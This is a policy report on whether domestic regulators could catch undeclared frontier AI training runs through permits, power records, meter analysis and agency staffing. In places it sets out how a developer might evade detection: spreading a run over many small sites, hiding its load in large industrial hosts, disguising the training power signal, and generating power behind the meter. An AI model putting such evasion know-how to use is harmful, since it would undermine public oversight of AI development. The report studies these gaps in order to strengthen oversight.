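# Why a domestic regulator might miss frontier AI training: capacity, capture and willingness

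## What does a domestic regulator control, and at which points can it fail?

Frontier AI training is the computation that produces the most capable AI models of its time. It runs for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, in buildings that can draw as much electricity as a city. These buildings stand on the territory of some government, which has ordinary legal powers over construction, power lines, imports and companies. Several proposals for governing AI start from that fact. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, because it is physical and only a few companies make it or own much of it.

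It is less certain that a government would notice a training run that broke its rules. Its agencies may lack people who can interpret the evidence, may have grown close to the firms they oversee, or may answer to politicians who would rather not know about violations. The question here concerns private developers inside a regulator's own jurisdiction, mainly in the United States and the European Union, and not states that hide their own projects, which pose a different problem.

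### What a training run needs, and who touches it

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, not its speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision that most frontier runs use. If 100,000 of them worked at a third of that speed, they would complete a run of Grok 4's size in about three months. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), that many chips draw around 130 megawatts (MW).

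Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 MW in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database estimates that such hardware costs $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

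Each of these inputs brings the developer, its landlord or its supplier into contact with a public body. In the United States the division looks roughly like this:

| What the run needs | Public bodies that touch it | What they are there to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Customs; the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Collect duties; control exports |
| Land and buildings | Town or county planning office | Zoning and building safety |
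| Cooling | Local water authority, state water agency | Share out water, limit pollution |
| Grid power | State utility commission; federal energy regulator for interstate lines | Fair rates, reliable supply |
| Generators | State or local air agency | Clean air |
| Staff | Tax, labour and immigration authorities | Payroll tax, working conditions, visas |
| Money | Tax authority, securities regulator, development boards | Revenue, investor protection, jobs |
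| The model itself | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models that firms volunteer |

Only the last row concerns AI specifically. A planning officer can properly approve a million square feet of server halls if the drains and setbacks meet the rules, without checking whether the halls will be used to train AI.

The division is also uneven within each row. Data centers can buy power from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant that delivers over the grid, or generate their own electricity "behind the meter", without using the utility's lines. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) describes the local utility as the most common choice. State and local authorities mostly regulate the wires that deliver this power, while the federal regulator handles interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Cooling uses around 40%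 of a data center's electricity and often requires water, and the US Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) cites an estimate that municipal systems supply 97% of that water. The service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) found that siting falls mostly to states and localities and that no single federal permit requirement covers every project.

States and towns fight over the powers they do have. West Virginia now forbids counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports.

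In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a legal duty to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In the United States, CAISI tests frontier models before release on a voluntary basis, as the James Madison Institute notes. A 2026 executive order added a "voluntary framework" for sharing models with the government, and Just Security argued that lawfully making it compulsory would have required existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and says the administration reportedly finalised it in August but declined to publish it. In this debate, "the regulator" refers to a dozen or more offices, most of which have no duty concerning AI.

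### Four steps between a run and a response

Suppose a law obliges developers to notify the government of very large runs, and a developer starts one without doing so. For the state to catch it, four things have to happen:

1. A record exists: a permit, a meter reading, a customs entry, an invoice.
2. The record reaches an agency with a relevant duty.
3. Someone at that agency recognises what it means.
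4. Someone with authority acts, by demanding files, opening a case or stopping the run.

The chance of success is the product of the four chances, each taken on the assumption that the steps before it went well. Take some invented figures, which are there only to show the arithmetic. Let a record exist 90% of the time, reach the right agency 60% of the time, find a reader who understands it 50% of the time, and lead to action 70% of the time. Then

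0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.189,

or about 19%. No step fails more than half the time, and the state still misses four runs in five. To catch nine in ten, it would need about 97% at every step.

The same figures give a rough idea of which improvements would help most. Perfect record-keeping would raise the total only from 19% to 21%, while training or hiring enough people to recognise the evidence 90% of the time would raise it to 34%.

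Having several agencies that each hold part of the evidence helps up to a point, because one can catch what another misses. If three agencies each have their own record and the same odds on the first three steps, each has a 27% chance of recognising the run, and the chance that at least one does is 61%. But if one government then decides whether to act, and its odds of acting are still 70%, the overall chance of action is 43%, and adding more agencies can never raise it above 70%. The calculation also assumes that the agencies fail independently, which is optimistic. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, at least five state senators, the parish tax assessor and every member of the development board signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) over a planned 300 MW data center, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). One company's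 contract terms therefore bound people in several offices that might otherwise have checked each other.

Trouble with the first two steps has already turned up around real data centers, though none of these cases involved a hidden training run.

Records usually exist for a large site, but they can lack detail or name a company other than the one behind it. Virginia had over 660 data centers in November 2025, and the state's air agency listed 184 construction permits for them; most existing data centers had not needed one. Quartz (2026) reported that Willowbend Capital submitted permit applications on Google's behalf and that Google's name did not appear in public filings.

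*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes how an NDA bound officials in Pima County, Arizona, over "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion Amazon proposal. Leaders of neighbouring Tucson, whose utilities would have supplied the water and power, said they were uninformed until late in the process. The project became public through a leak to a local news outlet. If a county can't tell the city that would have to supply a data center about it, there's little reason to expect the information to reach a national AI regulator on its own.

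Even with good data, a regulator may struggle to recognize frontier training. A utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that size alone does not identify a facility as an AI site. An official who has the developer's own logs must still decide which computation counts. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether to include the computation that generated artificial training data, and whether to count work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. They think such questions can be answered, but that it will be hard to turn the answers into clear rules because training methods are intricate and change quickly. They also warn that a threshold that catches too many models would spread regulators thin, especially given the government's "dearth of technical expertise".

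A regulator can act only if it has legal authority and is willing to use it. If no statute requires developers to report a training run, an official can understand the run fully and still have nothing to enforce.

### Capacity, capture and willingness

People who doubt that regulators would catch a violation tend to have one of three causes in mind.

*Capacity* is the staff, skill, money, data and tools an agency has for finding and understanding violations. A shortage does the most harm at the recognition step. It also weakens the two steps before recognition, because people have to collect records and build the systems that move them between offices.

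Under *regulatory capture*, an agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense, because of reward, dependence or shared outlook. Capture mainly affects whether the agency recognizes a problem and acts on it. An inspector who has come to share the firm's outlook may accept the first explanation offered for an odd power reading. Capture can also affect the earliest stage, if the agency lets the industry influence which records it collects.

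*Willingness* is whether those who direct an agency want a violation found and acted on. It most obviously affects whether the agency acts, but a government that does not want to know about a violation can also keep it from being found, by never requiring the relevant records or by not funding the office that would read them. From outside, withholding funds looks the same as a lack of capacity.

Capacity, capture and willingness are hard to tell apart in practice, as with the Louisiana NDAs. Susan Bourgeois, who heads the state's economic development agency, told reporters that without such agreements "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". That could be capture, if the officials had come to treat the company's wishes as their own duty. It looks more like willingness, because an elected government wanted the investment and accepted secrecy to get it. The secrecy may not have been necessary,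 since officials in nearby West Feliciana Parish landed a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the agreements online. NDAs may also help create a record of a company's plans. A county attorney in Kentucky told Kainz that signing was the only way for elected officials to stay informed about them. If so, one office gets the record but the NDA stops it from passing the record to the next.

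### Three different ways to miss

"The regulator missed it" can describe three quite different situations.

The regulator may not know the site exists, though this looks unlikely for a single frontier-scale site in the United States. Epoch AI, which has no legal powers, has used news reports, satellite images and published permits to build a database that covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026 (with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%). Such a search could find more, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and those that will stay below roughly 100 MW. There are also few firms to watch, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the country. A run spread over hundreds of small sites is a more serious worry. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers this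 scenario.

The regulator may know about a data center but not what a developer is training there, because the name on the permit is often not the developer's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Even a data center in heavy use may not be training a model. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, or how much of it they use.

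Or the regulator may know both and not act.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first two situations by separating checks for hidden data centers from checks that the use of known ones is accounted for. The two situations need different remedies. Satellite images and meter data can reveal an unknown site, but they do little to identify the model inside a known one. That requires logs, inspections, the cloud provider's customer records or a member of staff who talks. Neither kind of evidence helps when the people in charge already know and have decided not to act.

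### Better access, but not always a stronger motive

A domestic regulator has large advantages over a foreign intelligence service. Its government can make permits and tax filings a condition of doing business, send inspectors openly, and go to court if a firm refuses. It can also order a utility to hand over meter data, which a foreign service could get only with the utility's cooperation or by stealing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists what outsiders would otherwise rely on, including spies, leaks, whistleblowers and analysis of the power grid. Baker and colleagues rate national intelligence work as adversarial and of unclear effectiveness.

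A government wants its intelligence service to find a rival's training runs, but it may regard the same kind of run at home as an achievement. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a web page in December 2025 to help with air permits for data centers, it presented the page as a step towards making America the AI capital of the world (EPA, 2025). The agency could still punish a data center that broke the air rules, but its leadership had publicly committed to getting more data centers built.

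## What would permits and power records show, and does anyone collect them?

A regulator looking for undeclared training could begin with records that other offices already keep. Building and air permits show the size of a site before it opens, including its floor area, cooling equipment and generators, but not how heavily the machines are used afterwards or for what. Electricity records show how much power the site draws once it is running. A developer can hardly avoid creating them, because a frontier run uses hundreds of gigawatt-hours that somebody has to supply.

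### How much electricity a run needs

In the study of hidden computing mentioned earlier, Parshall considers a run of 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's, and gives the developer 740 days to finish it. About 19,800 H100 chips could do that if they ran continuously at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, they would draw 32 MW on average, as much as 26,000 American homes.

Two years is a generous allowance. It comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting, since a run that takes too long loses to a later one with better chips and better methods:

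T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

In this formula, g_H stands for how fast the computing power that a dollar buys grows each year, g_S for how fast algorithms become more efficient, and g_I for how fast developers' spending rises. The two-year figure assumes that an international treaty has slowed all three. At today's rates the formula gives about four and a half months, so a company racing its competitors would probably want to finish in something like 100 days. The same work then has to fit into a period 7.4 times shorter:

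19,800 chips × 7.4 ≈ 147,000 chips

32 MW × 7.4 ≈ 237 MW

(The estimate quoted earlier, of 130 MW per 100,000 chips, would put it nearer 190 MW.)

The total energy is the same either way, roughly 570 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A regulator could use that figure to estimate the most computation a site could have done. If a site full of H100s used 57 GWh in a year, it can't have carried out much more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever its owner reports. That limit depends on the hardware, since some newer chips use about half the energy for the same work. A high total doesn't prove that the site was used for training.

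A developer would struggle to hide the 237 MW needed for the 100-day run in another site's electricity use. Parshall assumes that a hidden load stands out once it exceeds a fifth of the host's consumption, so the host would have to average nearly 1,200 MW, more than the computing hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana could draw. Under the same assumption, around fifty industrial sites in the United States could hide the two-year run, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories.

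Parshall, though, is mainly concerned about a training run spread over many small sites that exchange results over ordinary network links. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s and uses about 26 kW with cooling, roughly as much as 20 homes. It would be easier to hide in a business than in a house, because about 943,000 US commercial buildings each use more than 25 kW on average.

Such a site would stand out because it draws power at a nearly constant rate around the clock. Its load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand, would be near 1, while most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5. In a set of 796 measured buildings that average at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, a search of utility records would flag about 3,700. The set consists mostly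 of university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different, but a utility could work through such a list. Most of the data already exist, since about 85% of US commercial meters are smart meters that take a reading every hour or every 15 minutes.

A search of power records would miss chips that draw electricity through a larger business's meter, if the business uses enough electricity to hide the chips' use. Finding them would require inspectors to visit buildings in person.

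### Utilities already search for hidden loads

Utilities have run searches like this for years, mostly for cannabis growers and cryptocurrency miners. The best-documented case is British Columbia, where by the early 2010s growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. That is more than Parshall's whole training run would use, but only 1.6% of the utility's sales. Parshall uses the lighting that police found in growing sites to estimate that 3,000 to 4,800 sites were stealing power, or fewer than half as many after allowing for the power used by fans and cooling. Before BC Hydro had smart meters, it recorded 430 to 594 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites.

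A provincial regulation of 2010 then required the utility to build a system that could estimate how much power was going to unknown, unmetered loads, and roughly where. BC Hydro installed smart meters and analysed their readings. Later it also compared the power entering each local line, or feeder, with the sum of the customer meters along it, and sent investigators where the two didn't match. By December 2015 it had 9,116 measuring points for this "energy balance", mostly devices already on its grid. BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80%, a figure that an opposition politician disputed.

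The energy balance contributed little to the decline in theft, which had begun in 2012, because BC Hydro started connecting the grid-side devices only in October 2014. Smart meters and the analysis of their data caused most of the decline. An energy balance would also not detect a developer who pays the bill, because it finds only electricity that no meter has recorded.

Other utilities look at each customer's consumption instead:

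- Sacramento's municipal utility sent the police lists of addresses on 90 occasions. By 2023 its threshold was 2,800 kWh a month, an average of 3.8 kW, or about a seventh of what Parshall's smallest site would use.
- Chelan County in Washington State had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018 and shut down 19 of them. One of its methods was to watch for sustained spikes in use.
- Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters from 2021 to 2025, and the yearly number rose from 379 to 1,900.

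(Parshall notes that AI wrote the appendices, which hold most of the detail on these cases.)

These precedents are good evidence that utilities can find loads much smaller than a data center, but weaker evidence that they would look for one. In almost all the cases, someone was stealing power or using a household account for commercial work, so the utility was losing money and had its own reason to search. A developer who pays the commercial rate is a good customer. Parshall concludes that a utility would find such a site only if a regulator asked it to search. BC Hydro, too, was legally required to build its energy balance.

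The searches also carry legal risk. The Sacramento utility was sued over its lists, and the threshold it used is public only because of court filings in that case. US law protects commercial customers' records less strongly than households', which would help an AI regulator, but the regulator would still need a legal basis for the request.

Leads do not always come from data analysis, either. In Britain in 2013, it produced 8% of five electricity suppliers' leads on theft. Meter readers supplied 26%, and tip-offs, the police and other sources together supplied 24%.

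False alarms would be a further difficulty with automatic detection. Parshall also tested detectors that look for the signature of training on the feeder itself, without using customers' meters. If each of the roughly 200,000 feeders in the United States produced one false alarm a day, there would be about six million a month. Cutting that to one a month nationwide would require a false-alarm rate some ten million times lower.

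Parshall assumes that grid data are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a government that can inspect its utilities. The analysis also leaves out sites that generate their own power, which makes the method less useful to a regulator because AI developers use such sites.

### Below about 10 MW, a data center looks like other buildings

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, explains why detection gets harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These look out of place on a building of perhaps 2,000 square metres. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

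A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a program that recognises data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every facility above 10 MW and missed the only four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this single analysis. They also think a developer who worked to conceal a site might hide a larger one, though they expect 100,000 chips to be difficult to hide.

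On Parshall's assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s could complete about 7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is a seventh of Grok 4's run, but seven times the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on a developer. A 1 MW site could complete about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, just short of the EU threshold. So runs a few times above a legal threshold, rather than the largest runs, are the most likely to escape notice at a single site, and they will become more common as chips improve.

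Electricity records are ambiguous in a different way, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and big hospital campuses also draw large, steady loads day and night. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match, since they are also halls of computers that run constantly. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects national energy statistics, has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. A regulator who saw 237 MW of constant demand would know that something very large was running, but not whether it was a frontier training run or a bitcoin mine.

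### Telling training from other work

Some investigators have settled this kind of question by experiment. In Russia's Dagestan region, engineers from the local power company suspected hidden cryptocurrency mining in two villages and cut off the internet without warning. Electricity demand fell by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines. In China's Jiangsu province, the authorities used network traffic rather than power data to trace 4,502 miners.

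*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a gentler method for a site the regulator already knows about. If the owner has declared that the site only runs finished models for users (inference), a power meter on the building's supply cable could test that claim.

The method relies on the regular rise and fall of power demand during training. Thousands of chips calculate in step for a fraction of a second, then draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because the chips are in step, the whole building's demand rises and falls with it. Inference produces no such steady cycle because users' requests arrive at random times.

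The beat drifts, however, because one slow or overheated chip holds up all the others. A standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the beat was steady but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving tone. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

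V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L − λ Σ |jump| ]

N is the number of frames, L is how far the chosen frequency stands out in a frame, each jump is the change in frequency from one frame to the next, and λ is the penalty for jumping. Training scores high because it produces one strong tone whose frequency changes slowly. Random noise could score high only if the chosen frequency jumped around between frames, and the penalty for those jumps cancels the gain.

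The method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did nothing to hide them, with the threshold set so that 1% of sites without a large run would trigger a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide their runs, and most of the disguises hardly worked. Against the best disguise, the method still detected 87% of runs when given a full day of readings. In a small-scale test, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

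These results all come from simulation. The model of power use during training is based on published measurements, but the team built its own model for inference, and nobody has checked it against a real facility. Companies have the whole-facility measurements that would show whether the results hold, but they treat them as proprietary.

The false-alarm rate of the day-long test looks manageable on paper. A 1% rate for every five-minute window would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, too many to follow up. The day-long test combines the windows and aims for a rate of 0.1% per site, which would wrongly flag one or two sites out of 1,400.

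Even a correct alarm wouldn't prove that a site is training a frontier model, because the meter only detects a repeating pattern in power use. Inference can repeat too, such as when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight. Some sites may lawfully fine-tune models or train small ones, which produces the same pattern, and the method can't tell how large a run is. Equipment that steadies a data center's demand to help the grid could also weaken the signal. Measuring closer to the chips helps. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fast probe on a processor's own power cable distinguished training from other work 97% of the time, but a regulator would need to get inside the building to install one.

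### What the US government asks data centers

All of these methods need power readings, but until 2026 the United States had no national survey of data centers' electricity use. The EIA's 2018 building survey had no category for data centers, and its annual census of utilities counts them as commercial customers, along with shops and offices.

The EIA grew out of a similar gap in information. *Information is Power* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, quotes a complaint from the 1970s energy shortages that the government was "woefully ignorant of basic energy facts". Congress responded by creating a federal energy agency that could collect figures from companies, and in 1976 it set up the office that became the EIA.

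On 25 March 2026 the EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington State and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies running data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one site, so a company with several sites could leave out the rest. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, the site, its servers and its cooling.

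On the same day, senators wrote to the agency in support of a mandatory annual survey. They argued in the letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, that the data would help stop large companies from raising families' electricity costs. The EIA (2026) replied on 9 April that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the fast-track approval it had used for them. It planned to run a second round in at least three more states, finish both rounds by 30 September, and then conduct a mandatory survey.

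Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the proposal, published on 27 November in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The new Form EIA-872 would go every year to data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of 1 MW or more. The EIA expects 1,400 responses, each taking about 8.7 hours to prepare, at a total cost of about $1.16 million. It will take comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the survey later that year. Despite the letter in April, the notice does not state whether companies would have to answer.

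The 1 MW threshold is low enough that the survey would cover nearly any single site that matters for AI rules, if its operator replied. By the arithmetic above, a site needs roughly 1 MW to pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 100 days.

But an AI regulator could do little with the answers. The EIA would collect each year's figures in the following year, so the electricity used by a training run from January to April 2027 would be reported in 2028, as part of a twelve-month total. A 2018 law on the confidentiality of official statistics would also limit the agency to publishing aggregates, and it bars regulators and law enforcement from using an identifiable company's answers without its consent. The rule makes sense, because companies are more candid with statisticians who can't punish them. But in terms of the four steps described earlier, a record would exist and the law would stop it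 from reaching an agency with a duty to act.

A rival proposal, the Data Center Oversight Act, would instead have the EIA publish information about individual data centers, including who owns them and how much power and water they use. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the bill in late October 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Companies that failed to report or gave misleading answers could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026).

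The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year, and the EU publishes aggregate results in a database. Here too, operators supply the figures, which show how much energy was used but not what the computers were doing.

### Reports from utilities, and a register that is only regional

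A utility's figures have one advantage over a survey of data centers, because the company under scrutiny doesn't report them itself. Congress has just extended this kind of reporting through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which it passed on 1 December 2026. The president signed the act on 3 December, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

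The act's sponsors were mainly concerned with electricity bills and permits. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), citing a Senate fact sheet, reports that utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra, the act does this by having the EIA revise Form 861, its yearly census of utilities. If the revised form keeps its present pattern, each utility will report one total for all its data centers. Analysts could then compare that total with what operators told the EIA in the new survey. A large gap would be a reason to look further, but it would not identify a particular site.

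The same report describes a federally approved requirement that utilities enter every customer of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The register appears to belong to PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in 13 states, so it is probably not a national list of the sites that matter most. PJM proposed the register in July 2026 as part of a plan that would have let it cut power to large users during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*).

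On 9 October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads. It said the rules for cutting power intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The change in how PJM tracks very large users went ahead (Breslin, 2026, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

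Supporters wanted the tracking for financial reasons. The Energy Department argued in a filing, quoted in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), that tracking each project would help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who made them necessary. A second proposal, from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, aims to prevent grid failures. It would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines.

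The 50 MW threshold would cover the 100-day version of Parshall's run, at 237 MW, if it took place at one site in PJM's territory. It would not cover the slower 32 MW version.

### Power and paperwork that stay out of view

Many of these records cover only electricity sold over the grid. When a data center generates its own power behind the meter, the utility records only what the site still buys, which may be little or nothing. Form 861 would then understate the site's electricity use, and a search of customer meters could miss the site.

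On-site generation usually appears in other records. Parshall points out that industrial plants with their own generators report how much electricity they generate to the EIA every month, and that the grid operator meters whatever they export. Turbines need fuel and, in most cases, an air permit, although a company might start them before it has one, as xAI did in Memphis. To work out a site's total power supply, a regulator would have to add its grid purchases to its own generation, and different offices hold the two figures. The EIA's pilots included questions about on-site generation, but each site received only some of the questions, and the notice for the new survey does not list the questions it will include.

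Confidentiality agreements between developers and local governments cause problems earlier. A planning office may know a project's expected power demand and the company behind it years before the site appears in any energy survey, but the agreements in Louisiana and Arizona described earlier stopped officials from sharing what they knew. Such agreements don't remove a regulator's legal power to demand documents, but the regulator has to know that there is something to demand and who has it. Vindman's bill would require companies to disclose whether a site's owners had signed such agreements with public officials, so a regulator would at least know which local governments to contact.

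The table below shows what each record would contain for the 100-day, 237 MW run, assuming the site buys its power from the grid.

| Record | Who supplies it | Sites included | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer meter data | Utility | All grid customers | A huge, constant load on one account, by the hour or quarter-hour |
| PJM's register | Utilities in 13 states | 50 MW and above | One entry on a list for grid planning |
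| Form 861, once revised | Utilities | Data centers that buy grid power | Part of one utility's yearly total |
| Form EIA-872, as proposed | Data center operators | 1 MW and above | The site's yearly consumption, in confidence, a year late |

The most informative of these records are the 15-minute readings from commercial smart meters, which no government agency routinely collects and which are far too coarse to identify training. Kimpson and colleagues found that their method needs at least two power readings a second. At one reading a second, its detection rate fell to about a third. A 15-minute meter averages 1,800 such readings into a single number, which hides the regular power fluctuations of a training run.

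Faster meters are ordinary equipment, and a regulator could have one fitted to a building's supply cable. The regulator would need legal authority, a way to keep the operator from tampering with the meter, and a reason to choose that building. No US agency has a programme to install these meters. Until one does, a regulator can learn from power records how much electricity a site uses, but not whether a model is being trained there.

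## Do the agencies have enough people who understand the evidence?

A regulator can use power records to find a building. To learn whether the machines inside are training a frontier model, somebody has to read the developer's logs, question its engineers and notice when an answer conflicts with other evidence. Planning offices and utility commissions don't hire people for that. The AI Office in Brussels does, and the nearest equivalents in Washington are CAISI, which tests models, and BIS, which tracks chips. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), though not a regulator, is a useful comparison because the government built it quickly and on unusual terms.

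### The AI Office grew more slowly than planned

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would open the next month with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in September 2025 the office had a little over 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. In mid-2026, about two years after the office opened, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the total was "more than 140", according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Either the office hired fewer people than it planned or others left.

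Most of the European AI Office's staff do not supervise frontier models. Its six units, listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, include "AI for Societal Good" and "AI in Health and Life Science". Enforcement falls mainly to the regulation and compliance unit and to the AI safety unit, which handles the riskiest models. Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A few weeks later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units together. If "most" means more than half, roughly 20 to 40 people do technical work on frontier models, or 14% to 29% of the office. A cybersecurity background is good preparation for testing whether a model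 can hack, but it helps less in deciding whether a log from a computing cluster shows a new model in training.

Pay was one reason the EU's AI Office hired slowly in 2025. Transformer found jobs there advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Staff also have to be EU citizens, and the Commission is under informal pressure to balance hiring among 27 nationalities.

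The gaps included senior posts. In September 2025 the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The Commission has since filled both posts. Matthieu Delescluse runs the safety unit, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, and the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate is the scientific adviser.

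The next round of hiring keeps most of the old terms. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts over 2027, if the budget allows. (ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), a news agency story, mentions 38 additional people, probably for the same posts.) Contracts last one year and can be extended to a total of six, and only EU citizens can apply. The Commission wants lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. Of the ten technical specialisms it lists, AI infrastructure, which covers chips, training hardware and the supply chain, is the closest match to the knowledge needed to recognise a training run.

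If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the two units. Looking for undeclared training would be a small part of the work these numbers cover, which also includes checking copyright policies, testing models for dangerous abilities and, under recent amendments, supervising many of the products that developers build on their own models.

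The Commission has expanded another enforcement team much faster. Steger and Khan (2025) object to this expansion in *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*. They report that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had 100 people in 2024 and 150 by January 2025, with a target of 200 by the end of that year. Christoph points out that this team had years of experience from enforcing competition law. The Commission has no similar pool of staff who have trained large models.

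### CAISI is small, and BIS is looking elsewhere

CAISI has a working budget of about $15 million for 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, breaks this down into $10 million from Congress and a share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that a technical employee on a salary of $195,200 costs the government about $350,000 a year in all. It then adds 10% for further overheads, and on top of that 18% for contractors and computing. At those rates the budget would pay for

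$15,000,000 / ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33 people.

IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, so 28 to 30 of the 33 would be technical, and nearly all of them would work on frontier models. This is an estimate of how many staff the money can pay for, and the real number could be higher if other agencies lend staff without charge.

Several people in Washington think the budget should be much larger:

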